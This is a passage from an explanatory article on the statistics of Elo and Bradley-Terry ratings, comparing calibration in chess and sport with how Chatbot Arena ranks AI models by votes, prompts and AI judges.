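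The measured frequencies hardly depend on the counting rules. Leaving out games between teams with nearly equal records changed them by less than half a percentage point on average, and leaving out the first half of each season by less than 0.7 points. Ignoring ties changed them by two points at most. However, each frequency is an average over decades in which the leagues changed. American football teams became much more evenly matched over the last 40 years of the data, while English football teams became less so over the last 60.

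The upset rate alone can't separate good ratings of evenly matched teams from bad ratings of unequal ones. If two teams are equally strong, the one with the worse record will win half their games, and no rating could do any better. Ratings assigned at random would also produce 50% upsets, even between unequal teams. Baseball's 44% upset rate therefore doesn't mean that its standings are bad at measuring teams.

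The observed upset rate is informative when compared with the expected rate, which is the average of the underdogs' predicted chances of winning. If ratings predict 45% upsets and 45% happen, they match the overall upset rate, even though the favourite often loses. If they predict 30% and 45% happen, the rating gaps are too wide. The upset rate also depends on the schedule, because a league that mostly pairs similar teams will have more upsets than one that pairs them at random.

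### Chess favourites score less than their ratings predict

The international chess federation, FIDE, has records of millions of games that can be compared with the Elo curve. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE on ratings for years, has repeatedly found that favourites score less than the curve predicts.

Sonas (2011), in *The Elo rating system*, used 1.54 million games played between October 2007 and August 2010. Players with a 240-point lead were expected to score 80% but scored about 76%, the forecast for a 200-point lead. Players with a 180-point lead were expected to score 73% but scored about 70%, the forecast for a 150-point lead. Throughout, players scored as if their lead were about five-sixths of the listed one. When Sonas multiplied every gap by five-sixths, the results followed the Elo curve closely, so the curve had the right shape but the ratings were too spread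 out.

In chess, favourites have scored less than their ratings predicted, mostly in games between weaker players. Sonas (2013), in *Overall review of the FIDE rating system*, found that favourites with a 200-point lead scored about 72% overall, against a forecast of 76%. They came close to the forecast when both players were rated 2200 or higher, but scored about 71% when both were below 2200. ChessBase's *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* reports a larger shortfall in 22,150 games from 2017 to 2019 between players rated in the 1900s and players rated in the 1400s. The favourites scored 86.6%, against a forecast of 92%.

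*Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) reports that the average score of players with a 200-point lead had fallen to 68%. Players rated 1000 and 2000 performed as if they were about 600 points apart. Sonas attributes this mainly to the formula used to set newcomers' first ratings. It often rated them too low, so they took points from established players as soon as they began to play.

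In March 2024, FIDE raised ratings below 2000 by 40% of their distance from 2000. It also began adding two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to each newcomer's first results, which pulls extreme first ratings towards the middle. In a simulation on games from 2022 and 2023, these changes removed about two-thirds of the gap by which favourites scored below what their ratings predicted.

In chess, draws make outright upsets, where the lower-rated player wins, much less common than that player's expected score. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, analysed 7.7 million games. When White was rated about 2500 and Black about 2300, White won 69% of games, drew 17% and lost 13%. Counting a draw as half a win, White scored 78%, slightly above the Elo forecast of 76% because White moves first. Black's forecast score was therefore 24%, but Black won only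 13% of the games. Draws also became more common at higher levels, from 22% of games at an average rating of 1800 to 40% at 2400, so the same rating gap can come with quite different upset rates.

### Football and tennis forecasts

Draws are too common in football to leave out of a forecast. In *Using ELO ratings for match result prediction in association football*, Hvattum and Arntzen (2010) fed Elo ratings into a regression that gives separate probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win. Over eight seasons, their Elo forecasts beat four of six rival methods and lost to the two based on bookmakers' odds. This is good evidence that the ratings contain useful information, but it doesn't test Elo's own percentages, because Hvattum and Arntzen used past matches to estimate how a rating gap affects the probability of each result.

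The economist Karl Whelan reports similar evidence in his lecture slides, *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias* (2026). Elo ratings explained 9.1% of the variation in match results, while bookmakers' odds explained 12.1%. Adding the ratings to the odds raised the variation explained by only 0.03 percentage points. The odds seem to include nearly all the information in the ratings, plus things like injuries and how particular teams match up. Forecasts can be well calibrated and still leave out this kind of information, as Ben's did.

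Tennis has no draws, and *Searching for the GOAT of tennis win prediction* (Kovalchik, 2016) measured calibration directly. It compared 11 published methods on 2,395 men's matches from 2014, with bookmakers' odds as a benchmark. The calibration ratio below is the number of wins a method predicted for the higher-ranked players, divided by their actual wins. A ratio above 1 means the method overrates those players.

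| Method | Winners picked | Calibration ratio | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers' odds | 72% | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Elo, whole careers | 70% | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| Elo, about one year of results | 67% | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Bradley-Terry, two years | 65% | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Bradley-Terry, one year | 62% | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The Elo version came from the news site FiveThirtyEight. Using players' whole careers, it overestimated the higher-ranked players' wins by 3%, but the margin of error was 5 percentage points, so there is no clear sign of the overestimation seen in chess. It picked the winner in 75% of matches involving a top-30 player and 64% of other matches.

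Bradley-Terry did much worse, predicting about 1,300 wins for the higher-ranked players, who actually won 1,631. This is probably because Kovalchik, following an earlier paper, fitted it to the games within each match. A small edge in single games adds up to a much larger edge over a match, so a percentage that is right for games will be too low for matches. The Arena forecast is likewise for one battle. If a voter prefers one model's answers in 54% of battles, and the battles are independent, that model has almost an 80% chance of winning the majority of 101 battles.

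A calibration ratio of 1 can also hide errors that cancel out. In the invented example, a forecast of 45% for the close battles and 95% for the one-sided ones would predict the right total of 140 wins, even though both percentages are ten points off. Counting correct picks is an even cruder measure. Tennis Abstract's *Measuring the Performance of Tennis Prediction Models* reports that the favourite won 76.9% of matches according to the bookmaker Pinnacle's odds and 75.2% according to FiveThirtyEight's Elo. Those percentages are consistent with a sample of 117 matches, which would make the difference two matches.

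### How many upsets to expect between AI models

The Elo curve gives the expected upset rates at three rating gaps. The last two columns assume that a quarter of battles end in a tie, roughly the tie rate for the runner-up on Arena's recent list.

| Rating gap | Expected upset rate, a tie as half an upset | Outright wins for the favourite | Outright wins for the lower-rated model |
|---|---|---|---|
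| 10 points | 48.6% | 38.9% | 36.1% |
| 30 points | 45.7% | 41.8% | 33.2% |
| 100 points | 36.0% | 51.5% | 23.5% |

The first and fifteenth models on Arena's November 2026 list are about as evenly matched as teams in English football. Models 100 points apart are less evenly matched, more like teams in basketball. If the lower-ranked of two top models wins on a few prompts, that is almost no evidence about whether the ranking is right.

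*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) found even less distance between good and bad models when experts were the judges. In the study, 678 people, mostly advertising and marketing professionals, chose between short campaign ideas from 16 models for 100 brands. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the 11,012 comparisons ranked DeepSeek Chat first and GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then an old model, last. The gap between them was 0.45 on the natural-log scale, or about 78 Elo points, so DeepSeek Chat should beat GPT-3.5 Turbo about 61% of the time.

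The 61% is the fitted model's forecast, not an observed share of votes. If comparisons were spread evenly across the 120 possible pairs, each pair would have about 92, and its observed win rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. An observed rate of 52% or 70% for this pair therefore wouldn't contradict the forecast.

Very different voting patterns can also produce the same 61% win rate, and therefore the same rating. Every judge might find the two models' ideas almost equally good and choose nearly at random. Or 61% of the judges might strongly prefer one model and 39% the other, in which case each judge's votes would be easy to predict from their earlier ones. Bhat and colleagues advise agencies to give more weight to cost, speed and safety than to such small rating gaps, and to let their own staff try the models. This advice is sensible, particularly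 if strong, opposing preferences explain even part of the win rate.

### Elo's forecasts when its assumptions fail

The percentages in the table are right only if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the votes well. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the formula on eight datasets, including 1.49 million Chatbot Arena battles among 129 models. The other datasets covered chess, Go, tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft, Hearthstone and the board game Renju.

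Researchers split each dataset in half at random and used one half to produce extra information about the players, such as separate ratings for the two sides. On the other half, they fitted Bradley-Terry with and without this information. If the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right, the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings, and the extra information can improve the fit only by luck. In all eight datasets, the improvement was larger than luck would explain.

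For Chatbot Arena, the first version of the test didn't reject the formula. Tang and colleagues then added information that can pick up matchup effects, where one model does better against a particular opponent than the ratings predict, and this version rejected the formula (p = 0.001). That result is somewhat less convincing because it came from a second attempt, but a further test, based on running Elo ratings, rejected the formula much more strongly.

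The departure from the formula was small, however. With about 750,000 battles in the test half, even a trivial departure becomes statistically significant. Going by the reported test statistic, the matchup information improved log loss by only about 0.00005 per battle. Using the ratings instead of guessing 50% every time improved it by about 0.03.

The researchers also had several rating systems forecast each game from the games before it. Elo2k gives every player several numbers instead of one, so it can represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The pairwise method uses only past results between the two players. The table shows log loss, which would be 0.693 if every guess were 50%.

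| Dataset | Average games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 |

Elo did better than the more flexible methods in most of the games, although its formula was wrong for every game. Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the total loss into the error that remains even with the best possible ratings, because the formula is too simple, and the additional loss from having to learn the ratings as results come in. Flexible methods reduce the first part but have more to learn, so they do badly when each player has only a few dozen games. With thousands of games per player they can do better than Elo, as they did in Hearthstone, a card game where the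 "players" were types of deck.

Chatbot Arena had by far the most battles per competitor, so the flexible methods should have had their best chance there, but they gained nothing. For predicting the next vote, one number per model seems to capture nearly all the useful information in a list of wins and losses, though that isn't very much. If there were no ties and every battle were equally lopsided, a log loss of 0.661 would mean favourites won about 63% of the time.

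Ratings that forecast well for pairs that usually meet can still be wrong about other pairs. Tang and colleagues constructed an example with five players who have a clear true order. The second player would beat the third 60% of the time, but they never meet. The second plays only the first, losing nearly every game, and the fourth, winning 70% of the time. The third plays only the fifth and wins 99% of those games. Even with unlimited data, Elo then rates the third player about 640 points above the second and gives it a 98% chance of beating the second, when the true figure is 40%. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the two players' confidence intervals were far apart, so they did not reveal the error.

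Arena's schedule is much less lopsided, but it isn't random. In the Chatbot Arena data, the ratings of the two models in a battle had a correlation of 0.37, so strong models tended to meet other strong models. Forecasts for a top model against a weak one therefore depend more on indirect comparisons.

### Checking Arena's percentages directly

Average log loss depends on both calibration and the ability to tell close battles from one-sided ones, so it can't show whether Arena overrates favourites as chess ratings do. Daynauth and colleagues' test on held-out votes can't show this either, because it added up each model's wins over all its opponents. A direct check would be to fit the ratings on older votes, group newer battles by the favourite's predicted chance of winning, and compare the favourites' predicted and actual win rates in each group.

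One reason to expect some overrating is that the model ahead in any pair, like the one in first place, is more likely to have had lucky votes. Suppose the true gaps within a group of models have a standard deviation of 15 points. Between two models with 1,000 votes each, the chance error in the gap also has a standard deviation of about 15 points, so on average only about half of a listed gap is real. With 20,000 votes each, about 95% of it is real. FIDE's two imaginary draws counteract the same kind of error. The other cause in chess, newcomers who take points from established players, shouldn't affect Arena in the same way, because Arena fits all its ratings at once.

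If Arena's gaps were as stretched as the chess gaps of 2007 to 2010, a 100-point favourite would win 62% of the time instead of 64%, again ignoring ties. Detecting that difference would take around 1,800 battles between models 100 points apart. For a 10-point gap, the forecast would be off by only a quarter of a percentage point, and detecting the error would take about 170,000 battles. The error would hardly matter when choosing between two of the top models, but it would matter more when deciding whether the leader is worth its price over a small, cheap model such as Granite 4.1 8B, because the leader's expected win rate would fall from 78% to 74%.

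## Whether the models can be put in one consistent order

Ratings place all the models on a single scale, but the votes may not be consistent with any single order. In rock-paper-scissors, each choice beats one rival and loses to the other, so no list from best to worst can describe the results. If votes on AI models partly follow this pattern, a higher-ranked model may keep losing to a lower-ranked one no matter how many votes are collected. Ranks could also change just because Arena paired the models differently.

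### Weak transitivity, strong transitivity and additivity

If model A beats model B in 60% of battles, excluding ties, and B beats model C in 60%, weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A's win rate against C to be at least the larger of the other two win rates, which is 60% here.

Bradley-Terry requires additivity, which is stricter still. The rating gap between A and C must equal the A–B gap plus the B–C gap. Adding gaps is equivalent to multiplying odds. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each pairing, so A's odds against C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance of winning. In rating points, two gaps of about 70.4 add up to about 141.

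| A's observed win rate against C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | holds | holds | holds |
| 80% | holds | holds | fails |
| 55% | holds | fails | fails |
| 45% | fails | fails | fails |

Only the 45% result makes a cycle, because C then beats A. With 80% or 55%, the order A, B, C still gives the right favourite in every pair, and only the predicted percentages are wrong. Researchers use "intransitive" for all three failures, so a study can report intransitivity without having found a cycle.

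### Matchup effects in sport

In sport, additivity fails when a player's style suits one opponent better than another. A left-handed tennis player's serve may trouble an opponent with a weak backhand far more than one would expect from the two players' ratings. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel argued in a 2022 paper that real-world games are transitive but not additive.

The blade-chest model of Chen and Joachims (2016) adds matchup effects to a rating. Each player gets two lists of numbers, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. A's matchup advantage over B is found by multiplying each of A's blade numbers by B's matching chest number and adding the products, then subtracting the same sum for B's blade and A's chest. This advantage can be added to the ordinary rating gap to forecast the result. Since each player's attack can fit a different rival's weakness, the model can represent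 a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Balduzzi and colleagues (2018) instead split a complete table of results into two parts. They convert each win rate to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and average each player's log-odds over the whole field, counting the player against itself as zero. The differences between these averages form the transitive part, which is the only part that ratings can express. The remainder is the cyclic part.

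The "cyclic part" can be nonzero even when the players form no cycle. In the 80% example, the log-odds are 0.41 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C and 1.39 for A over C. The averages for A, B and C are 0.60, 0 and −0.60, and the differences between them give a transitive part of 0.60, 0.60 and 1.19. Subtracting this from the log-odds leaves a cyclic part of −0.19, −0.19 and +0.19.

### Ratings that depend on who plays whom

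Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that if additivity fails, at least two schedules of games lead to different ratings, even with unlimited games. They also proved that any single schedule that connects all the players has exactly one best-fitting set of ratings. Readers therefore cannot tell from the ratings alone whether another schedule would have changed them.

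Their proof uses schedules so sparse that only one chain of games links any two players. In the 80% example, if A and C never meet, the fit can only add the gap between A and B to the gap between B and C, which puts A 141 points ahead of C. If B and C never meet but A plays both, A is 241 points ahead of C.

When there is a cycle, the number of games each pair plays can also decide the order. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 70%. Each model usually beats one rival and loses to the other, so none is the best. But if A and B play 800 games and each of the other pairs plays 100, A wins about 66% of its games, C 50% and B 34%, so a ranking by overall win rate puts A first and B last.

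A wins 560 games against B and 30 against C, which makes 590. C wins 70 of its games against A and 30 against B, exactly half of its 200, and this puts its rating halfway between the other two. The fit then needs the A–B gap *d* at which A's predicted wins match its actual ones:

800 × P(win with a gap of *d*) + 100 × P(win with a gap of *d*/2) = 590

The solution puts A about 119 points ahead of B, with C halfway between. The formula then gives A a 66% chance of beating B, which is close to the true rate, and a 58% chance of beating C, although C actually beats A 70% of the time. The 95% margin on the gap between A and B is only about 25 points, so A's lead looks secure. If B and C had played the 800 games instead, B would lead C by 119 points, with A halfway between.

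Arena's weighting would fix this case by treating every pair as if it met equally often. Each A–B vote would count an eighth as much, and all three ratings would come out equal. But that is only one possible schedule, and its results depend on which models are in the pool. Suppose C's developer enters an identical copy of C under another name. B now beats two of its three rivals and A beats only one, so the fit puts B about 70 points above A, although A still beats B 70% of the time. Entering variants of one model can therefore change how two competitors' models rank without changing the votes between them.

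Even when there is no cycle and every pair plays equally often, a leaderboard can put the wrong model first. In one setting of an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 88% of the time, so only A beats both rivals. But if each pair plays 100 games, B wins 128 and A wins 120, so Bradley-Terry ranks B first by about 21 points. In Xing's account, A is the best of the three, but its advantages take effort to notice, while C is obviously worse than B. A vote split close to 50–50 can therefore mean either that two answers are equally good or that voters missed an important difference.

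Hamilton and colleagues also propose a measure of intransitivity:

intransitivity = (1 + size of the cyclic part) / (1 + size of the transitive part)

The size of a part is the square root of the sum of its squared log-odds over all pairs, with each pair counted once from each side. A measure below 1 means the transitive part is larger. In the 60–60 example, the measure is 0.42 when A beats C 69% of the time, 0.48 at 80%, 0.88 at 55% and 1.48 at 45%. For the 70% cycle, it is 3.08.

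The measure gives identical players a score of exactly 1, the borderline value, even though their results are perfectly additive. It also needs a win rate for every pair. In simulations of rock-paper-scissors, it gave a clear indication early on but took more than 1,000 games per pair to settle, far more than Arena has for most of its pairs.

### Cycles and chance in human votes

Votes can form a cycle even if every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. Different kinds of prompts could have the same effect. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes this explanation for the cycles that earlier work found in language models' own preferences. However, mixing consistent orders can only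 produce a three-model cycle if the winning percentages add up to at most 200%, so the 70% cycle above is slightly too strong to have arisen this way.

Chance also creates cycles. If three models are exactly equal, each recorded majority is a coin flip, and two of the eight possible combinations are cycles. A quarter of such trios would show a cycle, however many votes each pair had. Counting the cycles in a results table proves little without knowing how many to expect by chance.

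Xing made this comparison with the same 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes that Huang and colleagues used when they changed the leader by deleting two votes. Xing dropped ties and any pair with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 74 pairs among 32 models. The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, measured by weighted squares. To see how much of this could be luck, Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes in which the Bradley-Terry model held exactly and each pair had its real number of votes. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in these sets and exceeded 3.5% in only 5% of them.

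More than half of the cyclic part could therefore be noise, but probably not all of it (p = 0.008). The excess over noise was weaker when ties counted as half a win, as they long did on Arena (p = 0.06), and it disappeared when pairs with few votes were also included. This is also a test of additivity, so it doesn't show that any three models really beat each other in a circle.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million Arena votes to find which pairs of models break additivity. They compared each pair's head-to-head results with those predicted from the two models' results against shared opponents. For unrelated models, the two matched almost perfectly on average. For related models, the better one won more often than predicted. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, compared with a predicted 60.3%.

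Votes between two versions of one model were as lopsided as if the rating gap were 1.37 times its actual size. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, in the same order. Counting ties as half a win lowered the first set of figures to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, because related models also tie more often.

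Bakshi and colleagues suggest that near-copies share most of their strengths and faults, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Comparisons between unrelated models depend more on taste. Pairs whose answers had similar wording showed the effect more strongly, which fits this explanation without proving it.

A multiplier changes the size of a gap but not its direction, so this effect can't create a cycle. Correcting for it hardly changed the ranking. In the older data, the average model moved by 2.2 points and none moved by more than 8. In the 2025 data, some models moved by up to 21 points after a correction based on how similar the answers were.

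The researchers also tried a method related to the blade-chest model, with four extra numbers per AI model. It improved log loss on votes held back from the fit by at most about 0.02%, and it did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs left out of the fit. If Arena's models have matchup effects like those of tennis players, the effects are too small or too irregular for this method to learn from the votes.

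A wrong order can also come from the rating method. In three-model simulations by Boubdir and colleagues, Elo produced wrong orders with a small K, the setting that controls how far each game moves the ratings. K was probably too small for the ratings to settle in the available games. Boubdir and colleagues present these wrong orders as failures of transitivity, but two of the models, A and C, never played each other, so the results could not contain a cycle.

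### Cycles in AI judges' verdicts

An AI judge can compare three models' answers to the same prompt in all three pairings, which Arena's visitors almost never do. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested whether such preferences are transitive on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences broke transitivity on 4% of prompts for three clearly unequal models and 8% for three similar ones. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21–23% whichever models it compared, compared with 25% for coin flips.

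Much of this came from position bias, where a judge favours an answer because of where it appears. Xu and colleagues had each pair judged in both orders and averaged the results. For GPT-4 Turbo, this produced 17–44% fewer violations than showing the answers in a random order. Some violations remained even on prompts where swapping the answers never changed the judge's preference.

GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, averaged over all the prompts, contained no cycles among the 20 models. Additivity still failed slightly. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's at 50%, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. If additivity held, GPT-4 Turbo's answers would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, but they won 72% of the time.

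Such deviations matter more on AlpacaEval than on Arena, because AlpacaEval's whole ranking depends on comparisons with one baseline model. When each of the 20 models was used as the baseline in turn, only 20% kept the same rank throughout. Some of the changes in rank were probably due to chance. Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, after a correction for answer length.

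How common cycles seem depends heavily on whether one counts trios or documents. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four AI judges compare eight systems' summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, only 0.8–4.1% of trios formed a cycle, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one. The share of documents is much higher because eight summaries make 56 trios, and a single cycle among them is enough for a document to count. Methods that remove cycles from the final ranking didn't consistently bring it closer to human scores.

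*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found practically no full cycles (0.0% of trios for every judge) when six small AI judges compared school texts by readability and student essays by quality. This is probably partly because they asked about each pair in both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie, which turned many potential cycles into ties.

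Most of the violations found in *TrustJudge* (2025) were trios where the judge called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but preferred A to C. These made up between 4% and 29% of all trios. They needn't be mistakes, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Since the paper counts such trios as violations alongside cycles, its rates can't be compared directly with counts of cycles alone.

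### Whether an approximate order is enough for the top places

Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistent verdicts do little harm to a ranking, because most occur between items of nearly equal quality. Under Bradley-Terry, reversing one verdict changes the fit's total penalty by exactly the gap between the two items' log-strengths. A reversal between near-equals therefore barely changes the penalty, while one between a good text and a bad one is strong evidence of a mistake.

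Brocai and Becker's least consistent judge, Gemma-3-4B, gave the same verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs when the order within each pair was swapped. Its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the human ranking, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. This is good evidence that a judge can get the broad order right while contradicting itself on close pairs. But Brocai and Becker concede that close pairs matter more when a leaderboard compares leading models of similar quality.

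Matchup effects can be compared in size with the gaps at the top of Arena. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that Bradley-Terry loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote because of its misfit. For nearly even battles, that corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points in a pair's win rate, or 15 rating points. The same conversion gives an error of only about half a percentage point for the gain that Tang and colleagues got from matchup information, though their method may have captured only part of the effect. Both estimates are based on older models.

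On Arena's November 2026 list, the runner-up would win its direct battles with the leader if a matchup effect of just over one percentage point favoured it. The fifteenth model would need an effect of about five percentage points, which should be rare if two points is typical, and Granite 4.1 8B would need 28. An approximate order can therefore separate the leaders from a small, cheap model, but it probably can't show which of two neighbours at the top would beat the other.

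The effect between related models makes little difference here. The top two, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, appear to be from the same generation. If the multiplier of 1.26 applied to them, Carbon's expected win rate would rise from 51.0% to 51.3%.

A first-placed model might still beat every rival. In poker games between ten models, reported in *Game Arena* (2026), GPT-5.2 had the best overall result and was the only model with an advantage over every opponent, winning between 57% and 76% of its matches against each. The results were less consistent lower in the ranking, where Claude Opus 4.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 59% of their matches but won 48% against o3, while Sonnet won 50%. These results are weak evidence of whether votes would show the same pattern, because poker rewards play against a particular opponent and answering a stranger's question doesn't.

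Arena could check its top places by running many more battles among the top five models. For an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52%, each of the ten pairs would need about 4,900 decisive votes. If a quarter of battles end in a tie, that is roughly 65,000 battles in total, or 0.7% of the votes behind the text ranking. Direct battles are also better for comparing a new version of a model with the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate between two related models to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates from battles against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off regardless of the number of votes.

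## How the ranking depends on the prompts and the voters

Even unlimited direct battles between two models would show only which one wins on the questions people happened to ask. Suppose model A wins 70% of coding battles against model B and 40% of the rest. If a fifth of the prompts are about coding, A wins 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46% overall and is rated 28 points below B. If three fifths are about coding, A wins 58% and is rated 56 points above B, even though neither model has changed.

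A and B would be level if coding made up a third of the prompts, which is close to its actual share on Arena. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* put software and IT at about 28% of prompts in November 2025, and a year later the category accounted for about a third of the text votes. If the two figures are comparable, that shift alone would take A from 11 points behind B to level.

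Writing, literature and language made up another 25% of prompts, and science 17%, with some overlap. LMArena also published a ranking in which each of the eight largest fields counted equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and Claude Opus 4.1 second, five points behind. The order was different in single fields, where Claude models led in software and mathematics, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored highly in medicine. The equal-weight ranking measures performance across fields rather than on Arena's natural mix of prompts. It isn't more correct, because few people ask as many legal questions as coding questions.

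### Harder prompts

Arena Expert, which opened in November 2025, ranks models only on prompts that appear to come from specialists. An AI model, DeepSeek-V3, classifies each prompt without using the answers. About 5.5% of prompts qualify, compared with about a third for Hard, an older category.

The scores of the top 30 models spanned 84 points on expert prompts, 66 on hard ones and 56 on prompts of all kinds. LMArena used equal numbers of votes for this comparison, so the extra noise in small samples doesn't explain the difference. The models may really differ more on hard questions, or the people who ask them may vote more carefully, and we can't tell which from the votes. The "expert" label also applies to the prompt, not the voter, so it would include a student who pastes in an exam question and picks the answer that sounds more confident.

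A model's position can change a lot between general and expert prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared 139 models on both, using data from 1 December 2025. Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were almost level on general prompts, at 1465 and 1460. On expert prompts, Grok scored 1440 and Opus 1545. Opus's predicted win rate against Grok was therefore 49% on general prompts and 65% on expert prompts.

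"Thinking" models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, gained a median of 15 points on expert prompts, while other models lost a median of 9. There were large exceptions, such as the non-thinking version of Opus 4.5, which gained 85 points while its thinking version gained about 52. The gap between the two versions could be due to chance, since several new models on the Expert list a few weeks earlier had margins of error of 25 points or more.

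Showdown, a rival leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, gives similar evidence. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the thinking versions of Claude models beat the non-thinking versions on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. Difficult prompts were too rare on Showdown for this advantage to affect the overall ranking much.

### A separate rating for each prompt

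A company that wants help only with SQL, a language for querying databases, learns little from an overall ranking. Only 0.6% of Arena's prompts were about SQL, and a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that Arena would need around a million votes in total to collect that many on SQL.

"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" trains a language model to predict ratings from the prompt. It replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a rating for each of 130 models, then trains the result on up to 1.5 million Arena votes with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The trained model produces a complete leaderboard for any new prompt.

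The researchers tested the prompt-specific ratings on 41,507 votes held out of training. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes somewhat better than giving every outcome the same chance, and the prompt-specific ratings improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. Tang and colleagues' flexible rating systems, which used only wins and losses, had gained nothing over Elo on Arena's votes, so the text of the prompt seems to contain much of the missing information. Some of the gain may come from predicting ties, because a very easy question can produce a tie whichever models answer it.

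Frick and colleagues also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the best predicted rating for it. In January 2025 the router competed on Chatbot Arena as a single model and took first place, 25 points above the previous leader. So different models were best for different prompts, and the router could often pick the right one. But a 25-point lead means winning only about 54% of battles against the previous leader, so choosing a model for each prompt brought a fairly modest gain. In February 2026, Arena launched its own router, Max, which uses more than five million votes.

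*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* also offers a better way to use the "both are bad" button. It adds an imaginary bad model with a strength of 1 and sets the chance of a "both are bad" vote at:

1 / (1 + strength of A + strength of B)

Two models that each have a strength of 1 would get this vote a third of the time, and two with a strength of 4.5 would get it a tenth of the time. A rating then gives some indication of how good a model's answers are, as well as how they compare with other models' answers.

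The method ranks models for one company by predicting the results of battles on the company's past prompts and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to those predictions. The predictions are still of how Arena's visitors would vote, and the company's staff may have different tastes.

### When voters want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but isn't included in the fit, such as who the voter is or what standard they have in mind. They proved that when votes depend on hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by their average win rate against the others, provided every pair is equally likely to come up and there are enough votes. Voting theory calls this the Borda count.

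When every pair of options meets equally often, the ratings rank the options by their actual wins. The fit matches each option's predicted wins to its actual wins, and an option with a higher rating has more predicted wins.

An average win rate shows how often people prefer an answer but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The invented numbers below show the effect with three answers, 80 well-off voters and 20 who need aid.

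| Answer | Benefit to each well-off voter | Benefit to each voter who needs aid | Average benefit | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice only | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 80% |
| Essay advice with a line about grants | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 50% |
| Full guide to the Pell Grant | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 20% |

Bradley-Terry puts the essay advice 337 points ahead of the grant guide, although the guide has twice the average benefit. More votes wouldn't change this, because a vote doesn't record the size of the benefit.

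Asking voters to score each answer would provide that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a standard least-squares fit to such scores does recover the average benefit. But a score of 20 would then have to mean the same thing from every voter, a difficulty that paired comparisons were meant to avoid.

The Borda count can also fail as a voting method by passing over an option that beats every rival head-to-head (*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, 2026). This happened in Xing's example of a leaderboard with the wrong model first.

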